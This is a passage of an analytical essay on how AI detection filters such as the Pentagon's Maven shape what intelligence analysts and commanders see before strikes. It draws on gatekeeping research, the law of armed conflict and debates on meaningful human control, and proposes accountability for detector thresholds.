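| More hostile posts on X (same study) | Such posts up by 23 percent | 2.5 degrees colder |
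| X's ranked feed switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | Posts from news organisations 58 percent less common | Policy priorities slightly more conservative, no change in polarisation |

All of these changes clearly affected what people saw, but their effects on beliefs were small or too small to detect. People often did not notice that their feed had changed. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74 percent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

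The longest of these experiments had a similarly small effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings over six months on 9,386 users of Facebook, X or Reddit. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, though only one of the five rankings was designed to increase it.

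Gauthier and colleagues' result is the closest to agenda-setting, because the ranked feed changed which policy issues people prioritized. Switching the ranked feed off for people who were already using it did not reverse the effect, probably because the ranking had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from the rest. If analysts build watch lists from the alerts they receive, a poor alert threshold could likewise keep affecting their work after someone corrects it.

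The weak effects on belief may not extend to military filters. Nyhan and colleagues suggest the effects were weak because political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, Facebook is a small part of the information they get, and political opinions are hard to change. An analyst judging whether a particular valley is empty usually has no long-held opinion about it, and the images may be most of the evidence.

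Factual knowledge is therefore a better comparison than political opinion. In another of the 2020 experiments, described by Princeton University (2023), a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months, which greatly reduced the political news they saw. Iyer reports that these participants knew less about the news, but the difference was not statistically detectable after researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook users generally. A filter that removes the only image of a launcher should reduce an analyst's knowledge much more, because the analyst can't learn about the launcher from television.

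### Three claims about an analyst's screen

Gatekeeping theory suggests that a filter limits what analysts can judge, and two cases from intelligence work directly support this. GCHQ's analysts could open only what appeared in their index of search results, and NORAD's radar settings hid slow objects from its operators. In both cases the filters determined what a person could examine, though neither case shows how many important things they hid.

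Agenda-setting theory suggests that analysts will treat whatever produces the most alerts as the most important. No published study appears to have tested this on intelligence analysts. The inflation result is a reason to doubt this prediction, because an analyst ordered to find launchers already considers them important, and 600 truck alerts may not change that.

Alert counts could still mislead analysts about how common each type of equipment is. Suppose an area contains 100 trucks and 100 launchers, and the detector finds 80 of the trucks but only 20 of the launchers. An analyst who counts confirmed alerts will report four times as many trucks as launchers. A commander might then conclude that the enemy is moving supplies rather than preparing to fire, even though the analyst never thought trucks mattered more.

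A filter's categories may also shape the questions that analysts ask. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how researchers moved from asking which issues receive attention to asking which attributes of an issue do. An analyst who reads the label "truck" may ask where the vehicle is going, while one who reads "possible launcher" would ask about its range. If a school is labelled "building", the analyst has no reason from the label to ask who is inside.

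The military evidence for this is indirect. In their drone experiment, Yeh and Wickens measured how marks affected what people noticed, not what they asked. The BND had fewer search terms for terrorism and got weaker results against it, but those results also concern what the agency found.

Researchers could test the effects of alert volume and categories by adapting the New Haven experiment. They could give two groups of analysts the same full images, but mark mostly trucks for one group and mostly launchers for the other. Each analyst would estimate how many trucks and launchers were present, write a summary for a commander and choose where to send the next drone. Differences in the estimates and summaries would show the effect of alert volume. To test categories, they could mark the same objects for both groups but give one group more detailed labels, then compare the questions the analysts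 asked.

### Where the comparison with editors breaks down

Mr. Gates had the rejected stories on his desk and could reconsider any of them. An analyst who receives only alerts is more like one of the newspaper's readers. The analyst is also a gatekeeper, deciding what to pass to a commander, but can choose only from what the software has let through.

Readers usually have more than one news source. The Chapel Hill voters McCombs and Shaw studied had nine main ones, so a story missing from one newspaper could appear in another. A military analyst may have only a single drone feed. Maven combines many feeds, but they are little better than one if the same detector filters them all. Similarly, McCombs and Shaw found that different news outlets largely agreed on the major stories, partly, they thought, because the outlets used the same news agencies.

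People can also question an editor. When White asked Mr. Gates about his prejudices, he answered frankly that he disliked President Truman's economics, among other things. His readers presumably knew much less about him, but they could compare his newspaper's choices with a competitor's. An analyst may not know who chose the detector's labels and threshold, and may not have another detector to compare it with.

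Even a fair and careful news editor is a poor model for a filter that has to find things people are hiding. Gatekeeping research mostly concerns stories that somebody wants published. News agencies sent Mr. Gates far more than he could print, and politicians compete for coverage. Some people do try to keep things out of the news, but launcher crews hide routinely, and a crew that discovers what the filter misses can exploit that weakness repeatedly.

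Analysts depend less on the filter than newspaper readers do on an editor, because analysts can look for more information themselves. They can ask for another flight over a valley, point a different sensor at it or search the archive for last week's images. These searches could correct individual misses and the effects of alert volume and categories, if analysts regularly looked at places and types of object that had produced no alerts.

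Analysts compete for reconnaissance flights and need a reason to request one, which they seldom have when the screen shows no detections. What they can find in an archive depends on how it is indexed. If it stores only the detector's labels, a search for "launcher" will miss an improvised launcher that the software labelled a truck. An analyst who has heard that the enemy is converting farm trucks can check every truck parked beside a barn if the archive keeps the full images.

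## Whether reviewing machine-selected material is meaningful human control

Even if an archive keeps every image, an analyst may have no reason to search it before a strike. Suppose a drone films a farm for six hours while software picks out short clips for people to review. In the fifth hour the software flags a truck carrying rocket tubes. A reviewer watches the clip, checks the truck against a satellite image and correctly confirms that it is a launcher. The screen shows no people at the farm, so a commander approves a strike.

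Three hours earlier, the drone filmed eight civilians walking into a house 40 metres from where the truck later stopped. Branches partly hid them, so the algorithm scored them below the alert threshold and no one watched the stored clip. The strike destroys the launcher and kills the people in the house.

The reviewer identified the truck correctly, and a person decided to attack it. But nobody decided that the commander should not know about the people in the house. The software determined what the reviewer and the commander saw, and they controlled only whether to attack it. If the commander had seen the clip, they could have waited for the truck to leave or chosen a smaller weapon. They might still have attacked if the launcher was about to fire on a town.

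Meaningful human control is a disputed standard requiring that people, not machines, actually govern decisions to use force. Whether this strike meets the standard depends partly on whether it covers how information is selected before the decision.

### Four versions of the standard

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted people to control each attack, and its requirements included adequate information about the target and its surroundings. The group's *Evaluating human control* calls the phrase a placeholder for the recognition that people must keep some capacity for control. Of the four main versions, Article 36's covers the missing clip most directly, though it leaves open how a commander would know that information was missing.

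The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also calls for meaningful human control, but is more specific about what the law of war requires. According to an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate said that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though they need not always control the weapon directly. A commander who does not know about the people in the house cannot anticipate their deaths, so this version of human control gives a good reason to care about what a filter hides.

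However, the ICRC was discussing autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. These limits would not have helped at the farm, because a rocket launcher is military by nature and a person approved the strike on it.

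The American version refers to judgment instead of control. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, according to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A guided missile fired at the truck could fit that definition no matter how much evidence the operator had not seen. The phrase "appropriate levels" sets no minimum for that evidence, though someone could argue that judgment based on incomplete evidence is not "appropriate".

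The fourth version, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", comes from the Geneva talks that states hold under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, states should test such systems in realistic conditions and reduce automation bias and bias in the systems' data.

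Those requirements would apply to the farm's detector if engineers built it into a drone that attacked by itself. The detector could miss the same people when it sends clips to a reviewer, but the requirements do not apply then because a person decides whether to attack.

### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, summarised it for the preparatory meeting of the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The report now requires "control and human judgement", in that order. Israel had supported the new wording because the older wording could suggest continuous human control over a weapon. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could suggest that a machine might control itself.

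States also removed wording that would have helped people judge a filter. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. The December draft had asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that such understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text asked only that it be possible. An army might satisfy that wording by keeping a filter's miss rate on file, even if no reviewer has read it.

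The final report still describes systems that can identify, select and engage targets. Just before the group adopted it, in den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. The description excludes attacks on a specific target or group of targets that personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, according to another United Nations transcript.

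This explanation leaves unclear whether an officer who approves a group of ten trucks proposed by software has determined the group or only accepted it. One delegation argued, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed, that once personnel have determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". At the farm, a person made that judgment about the truck, but based it on clips that software had chosen.

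In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. By one campaign group's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Until then, the existing law of war governs both autonomous weapons and strikes like the one on the farm.

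### Feasible precautions in attack

The most relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari notes that this duty is also part of customary law.

Sari divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target may lawfully be attacked, and identifying the particular person or object. At the farm, the reviewer identified the truck and could see that it was a military objective. The drone and the software gathered most of the information. The reviewer could check whether the clip was reliable, but not whether the lack of other clips meant there was nothing else relevant to see. Even so, the reviewer probably met the duty,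 because a second source confirmed that the truck was a launcher.

Other parts of Article 57 cover the people in the house. An attacker must take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander expected no such harm because the screen showed no civilians. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians, and Norway's delegate in Geneva pointed out that this means reassessing an attack as circumstances change.

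"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If rerunning the detector on the farm's video with a much lower threshold for people produced 30 ten-second clips, watching them would take five minutes. Watching all six hours at ten times normal speed would take 36 minutes. Neither check was feasible if the launcher was about to fire, but both probably were if the crew had parked it for the night.

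It is harder to say whether the unwatched clip counts as information the commander had. The United States suggested in Geneva that people should weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using information "reasonably available at the time". The army had the clip on its own server, but the commander had no sign that it existed.

If the law judges a commander's decision only by the information that reached the commander, an army could reduce what its commanders have to consider by showing them less. Under a better reading, it would also matter whether the operation's planners took feasible steps to find what the filter had left out. Under that reading, a commander who acted in good faith might have broken no rule even though the army as a whole had taken too few precautions.

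### Compared with what?

Defenders of machine triage can reply that no commander has ever seen everything. Staff officers discard most reports before a briefing, but few people would say that a general who approves an attack after a ten-minute summary has lost control of it. Requiring someone to watch all the footage would imply that nobody had control before Maven either.

People may also see more with a filter than without one, as in the earlier example of 10,000 image tiles. A commander with more information has more control over an attack, even if software selected that information.

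Several governments also argue that people can exercise control before an operation starts. Singapore's delegate in Geneva said that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. Israel's delegate listed system design, operating limits and mission planning among the ways to exercise human judgment. By the same reasoning, people control a filter when they test it and choose its settings, before any reviewer opens a clip.

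These are good arguments against requiring a person to watch everything. But comparing how much people see in total can hide a greater risk in each strike. Suppose civilians are present at all 30 farms in an area. Without software, an analyst watches one farm for a whole shift and has a 90 percent chance of noticing the civilians there. With software, the analyst reviews clips from all 30 farms, which show civilians at 15.

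The software has therefore revealed far more civilians than the analyst could have found alone. But the commander used to have video of only one farm and would probably not have attacked the other 29 without evidence. Now all 30 are possible targets. For any one strike, the chance that the commander doesn't know about the civilians has risen from 10 percent to 50 percent. Whether the software makes attacks safer depends on both how much it finds and how many more attacks it leads to.

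The comparison also measures how well people are informed, which is only part of control. Even if an autonomous weapon were more accurate than any soldier, people would still not be choosing its individual targets.

### Questions a commander can't put to a filter

A commander can question a staff officer but not a detector that only scores images. If the commander asked who lived at a farm, an analyst who had watched it all morning might remember people walking to the house, even if they hadn't seemed worth reporting. Newer models that can answer questions about video narrow this difference, but only if the army has kept the footage and someone thinks to ask. Questioning staff has limits too, because they forget things and some tell commanders what they want to hear.

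Different people tend to overlook different things. If 20 analysts each watch one farm, an analyst who is bad at spotting people under trees will miss them at only that farm. A single detector with the same weakness that searches all 20 farms may miss them at every farm with trees.

A person's approval can also lend authority to a choice that software has largely made. The record of the farm strike would name the officer who approved it, but no one responsible for withholding the clip. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in Washington that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio reports that she said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. Her expert testimony did not measure how often this happens.

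Pakistan's delegate in Geneva distinguished between care and capacity. If the rules required only care, a diligent commander would satisfy them whatever the system could do. Pakistan also wanted people to have the capacity to put their judgments into effect. The commander at the farm may have taken every care, but had no capacity to act on information the filter had withheld.

### Strikes in Syria, Somalia and Iran

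Public evidence about real strikes is too limited to settle the argument, but it supports the claim that software can show people things they would otherwise miss. In 2019 US forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) describes the attack in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

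The attack killed two men and severed the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Detecting the vehicle gave the commander a target but did not establish who was inside.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The Intercept's version is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, but the rise does not show that Maven caused it. President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and operators there at first stopped using the software. The number of strikes that Maven aided is also secret, so outsiders can't compare them with other strikes or check the claim that Maven makes strikes safer.

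Even less is known about how reviewers approved the strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war against Iran. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

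No public account establishes what Maven showed the people who reviewed that target, or whether it had discarded images that would have identified the school. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, the reviewers may have relied on an old record that no detector had filtered. In that case, a better alert threshold might not have helped, but requiring reviewers to look at recent images of the site might have.

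### Conditions for controlling what is shown

A commander who could question a filter as thoroughly as they can question a staff officer would keep much of the control they had when staff officers selected the material. To do so, the commander would need access to what the filter discards, known miss rates, enough time, and the power to change the filter.

With access to the discarded video, the reviewer could have searched it for people near the truck. But commanders would have to require such a search before every strike, at least when there was time. The search would still fail if the drone had deleted the video or never sent it to the ground.

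Miss rates determine what an empty screen means. Suppose there are civilians at 30 percent of farms like this one, and the software never reports people who aren't there. If r is the software's recall for people at such farms, the chance that civilians are present when the screen shows none is

0.3 × (1 − r) / (0.3 × (1 − r) + 0.7)

| Recall for people at such farms | Chance that civilians are present when the screen shows none |
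|---|---|
| 0% (no label for people) | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

The screen looks the same in every row, so a commander who doesn't know the recall can't tell whether an empty screen is strong evidence or no evidence at all. The recall figure also has to come from conditions similar to those in which the system is being used. At the Washington hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, similarly urged policymakers to ask what happens when a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

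The military may have enough analysts for the extra checks. In the war against Iran, Maven helped US forces strike an average of about 342 targets a day. Spending five minutes per target on low-scoring clips would take about 29 hours of work a day, or four analysts on eight-hour shifts. Watching six hours of video per target at ten times normal speed would take 26 analysts. Many targets won't have that much video, and the busiest days would need more people, but neither number is large for a platform with tens of thousands of users. Delaying the strike may be harder than finding the staff, since a check is useful only if the commander waits for it.

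Even if a military met all these conditions, the strike could still kill the people in the house, who might have gone inside before the drone arrived. Human staff don't fully meet the conditions either, since armies rarely know how often their officers leave out something important. Asking more of software is still reasonable, because engineers can test it on thousands of images and one weakness can affect every unit that uses it.

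A reviewer who did find the people in the house would need the authority to stop the strike, or a quick answer from someone who had it. The reviewer would also need a way to get the threshold for flagging people lowered at similar farms. Letting every reviewer change it alone could flood colleagues with false alarms, so a supervisor might have to approve the change. But if only distant engineers can alter the settings, and they take months, a reviewer could stop this strike while the same filter keeps missing people at the next farm.

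## Whether control passes to those who design and set the filter

Nobody watched the clip of the people at the farm because it scored below a threshold that someone had chosen, perhaps months earlier and without considering that farm. The reviewer and the commander did not help choose it. If they did not control what appeared on the screen, the people who chose the threshold, labels, training images and order of alerts might have controlled it.

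### Who makes each choice

Several organisations make these choices for Maven, and which of them makes which choice is only partly public. The middle column of the table is an inference from how such systems usually work.

| Choice | Who probably makes it | What is public about Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Label set | A programme office, with engineers | The project planned 38 classes, but no full list is available |
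| Training data | The agency that holds the images, with contractors | The NGA took over the vision models in 2022 |
| Threshold | Engineers set a default, which units may adjust | Nothing |
| Ranking rule | The company that builds the display, on its customer's instructions | Palantir builds the display, but its ranking rule is secret |
| Data shown on the map | Users | Users can switch types of data on and off |
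| How long to keep discards | Whoever runs the sensor and pays for storage | Nothing |

According to CSIS, from 2022 the NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the CDAO to take over all oversight of the platform. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes his aim of creating "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". His memo also moved the contracts to an Army purchasing agreement and made the Pentagon's research and engineering office responsible for authorising the system to operate.

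The order may not cover the detectors. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Katrina Manson said that in theory nothing would change for the NGA's part of Maven, but that she would be looking into what happens to it. If nothing does change, one office now oversees the screen and another trains the models that determine what appears on it. The published passages of the memo assign offices and contracts, but not thresholds or labels.

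Users can also add their own filters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, which the company says lets users write the rules that trigger a notification. An officer could write a rule that reports any launcher within 20 kilometres of a road. But the rule can only pick from launchers that a detector has already found, so the officer's choice depends on the engineers' earlier choices.

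### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a test for human control that can apply to choices made long before a strike. The paper adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own.

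For machines, this becomes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires at least one designer or user who can understand what the system does and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible. Nobody has to be present when the system acts, so someone who set a threshold in March could in principle control what an analyst sees in September.

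Suppose engineers set the farm's threshold in March for general surveillance and considered one missed person as bad as 20 false alarms. Under the cost rule, the software should then show any clip with more than about a 5 percent chance of containing a person. The clip of the people walking to the house had a 2 percent chance, so the software hid it. In September the commander was planning a strike 40 metres from that house. If missing a person there was as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the software should have shown any clip with more than about a 0.01 percent chance.

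The fixed threshold therefore fails the tracking condition. Engineers set it to save analysts' time, and it could not adjust to the commander's need to know about civilians. Engineers could fix this by making the software lower its threshold for people around any proposed target.

Tracing fails if the engineers understood the scores but did not know that commanders would rely on them for strikes, while the commander understood the strike but not the threshold. One person could have met the condition by knowing how often the detector missed people under trees, knowing what commanders would use it for, and accepting responsibility for the setting. Training might help users gain this understanding, but Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven had lacked formal training because it was not yet an established programme with its own budget.

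### The case that designers are in control

The Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and can fire without an operator's approval. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, quotes an argument that people still make the gun's targeting decisions, because its software applies engineers' judgments about what counts as a threat. DiNapoli accepts that this kind of programmed control can be meaningful.

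By the same reasoning, the people who trained the farm's detector and chose its threshold decided in advance that a shape half hidden by branches was not worth a reviewer's time. A reviewer who rejects a clip affects one strike, but the threshold affects strikes by every unit that uses the detector until someone changes it.

But C-RAM's engineers have a narrower problem, since they know roughly how an incoming mortar round will behave. Someone choosing a threshold in March could not have foreseen this farm, but could have foreseen this kind of failure, because Maven's detectors had already done badly in snow and jungle. It is fair to hold designers responsible for releasing a detector without testing it on people under trees, but not for failing to predict where these eight people would walk.

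It is also hard to say which designer was in control. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Suppose information about civilians passes through five stages: planning the flight, labelling the training images, training the detector, setting the threshold and ranking the alerts. If each stage preserves 90 percent of what reaches it, only 59 percent (0.9⁵) reaches a reviewer. Nobody chose to lose the other 41 percent, and each person can truthfully say that their stage lost only a tenth of what reached it.

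Designers are also outside the chain of command. A commander can question, overrule or dismiss a staff officer, but has no such authority over a vendor's engineers. The engineers have no say in whether a strike goes ahead. A commander can therefore lose control over what the screen shows without anyone else gaining control over the strike.

Blame may still fall on the people nearest the event. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to ProPublica, nobody responsible for developing or installing that system faced known consequences. Madeleine Elish, a researcher DiNapoli cites,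 uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's faults.

### Sharing control over a system's life

DiNapoli argues that human control is meaningful if people can understand a system's outcomes and shape them, whether by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it and correcting its behaviour. Control can be shared among several people and exercised at different stages. Less control at one stage requires more at another, so people who didn't design a system may have to supervise it more closely than those who did.

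Reviewers and supervisors can control false alarms well because they can see them, but they have much less control over missed detections, which they usually can't see. Almost all the control over misses therefore has to come from design and testing, the stage furthest from the battlefield.

DiNapoli argues that people need not examine everything the machine processed, just as a conductor need not play every instrument. But a conductor hears the whole orchestra and can notice mistakes. Supervisors of a filter need a similar way to notice its mistakes, such as regular checks of the discarded material, before they can share control over what it removes.

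DiNapoli also gives an example of how responsibility can follow control. A commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If the description was wrong, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone misidentified a yellow hat as blue, its developers may be responsible.

The farm fits neither case, because the commander gave no wrong instruction and the software hid low-scoring clips, as its makers intended. The error was accepting, for use in strikes, a threshold that would hide many people under trees from analysts. Sharing control works only if someone has the job of making that decision, and existing rules do not clearly assign it to anyone.

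### Weapons reviews, Directive 3000.09 and the EU AI Act

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Whether this includes software that only helps people choose targets is disputed. A broad reading of "means or method" could include it, since such software changes how an army fights.

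American weapons reviews probably leave out most triage software. DiNapoli cites Michael Meier, a senior Army lawyer, who discussed three programs that the Army tested in 2020. One combined sensor data, another recognised threats and produced coordinates, and the third matched targets with weapons. None was a weapon, so Meier thought such systems would never get a weapons review. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but does not accept a legal duty to review new means and methods of warfare.

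A review might not have helped at the farm anyway. A detector that misses half the people under trees is not unlawful in itself, because a commander could use it alongside other sources. Reviewers would have to ask how a particular unit planned to use it, and ask again whenever engineers changed the threshold.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has the sort of procedures a filter needs, but it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't apply to a filter that sends clips to a reviewer. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. If the directive did apply to filters, moving a detector from desert to wooded farmland might well count as a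 substantial change. The directive also requires that the relevant staff be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the January 2023 version was the latest. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No updated text appears to be public. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgment.

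CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead. CSIS's proposal would bring the farm's filter under the directive's rules on testing and design, but perhaps not under its senior review, which exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Removing that exemption would delay updates. When Maven's team had its models retrained overnight for Ukraine, waiting for three senior officials to approve the change would have left analysts with the worse version.

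The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, in a year when the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. In July, it was uncertain whether the bill would pass. Its store of reports would help with failures that somebody notices, but missed detections often go unnoticed.

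The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company supplies them. It leaves these uses to international law and to national governments, which are responsible for their own security. An army could therefore buy the farm's detector without the protections that might apply if border guards used it to find people. In border guards' hands, the detector could count as a high-risk system. Its maker would then have to state its accuracy, make it record events automatically and design it so that users could guard against relying on it too much.

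### Giving someone authority over the threshold

An army cannot adjust or test a filter that its vendor won't let it inspect, so contracts are one place to start. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied the language model used in Maven and refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The rule would stop a vendor from secretly raising a threshold. It wouldn't by itself give the military a description of the training data, the scores of discarded clips or a copy of the detector to test. Contracts would have to require each of these, and someone in government would need the skill to use them.

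With that access, the military could show the detector's miss rate on the screen, so that a commander would know how much to trust an empty screen and when to ask for a search. But the figures go out of date when the software changes or the enemy adapts. If nobody has tested the detector in similar conditions, the screen should show the miss rate as unknown.

A log of changes would let investigators find out who set a threshold, when and why. GCHQ already required a written reason for each selector. But a recorded reason can still be a bad one. U.S. Bank justified its cuts in alerts in internal memos and kept missing suspicious transactions. The log should also begin with the original settings, because a record of changes alone leaves out decisions that nobody revisited, such as a default threshold or a label set that never included ambulances.

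Limits on adjustment in the field need to treat lowering an alert threshold differently from raising it. A unit could be free to lower the threshold for people near a proposed target but need approval to raise it. This would stop a tired unit from hiding civilians to shorten its queue. Some civilians could still go unseen, because analysts may not reach every alert. Users could also get around the limit by switching off a type of data on the map, so that would need approval too.

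The most important change would be to require a named officer to approve each threshold for a stated use, such as finding people before a strike. This would largely satisfy the tracing condition for the threshold and put the choice inside the chain of command. Named people would also have to answer for the labels and the training images. The approvals would have to be few enough for the officer to understand each one. With 38 labels and four kinds of terrain there would be 152 thresholds, so it would be better to start with the few that matter most in a strike, such as those for people and ambulances.

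The officer would need the miss rates, time to study them and the power to keep an untested detector out of use. Without these, the officer could be blamed, like the captain of the McCain, for a system that other people had designed.
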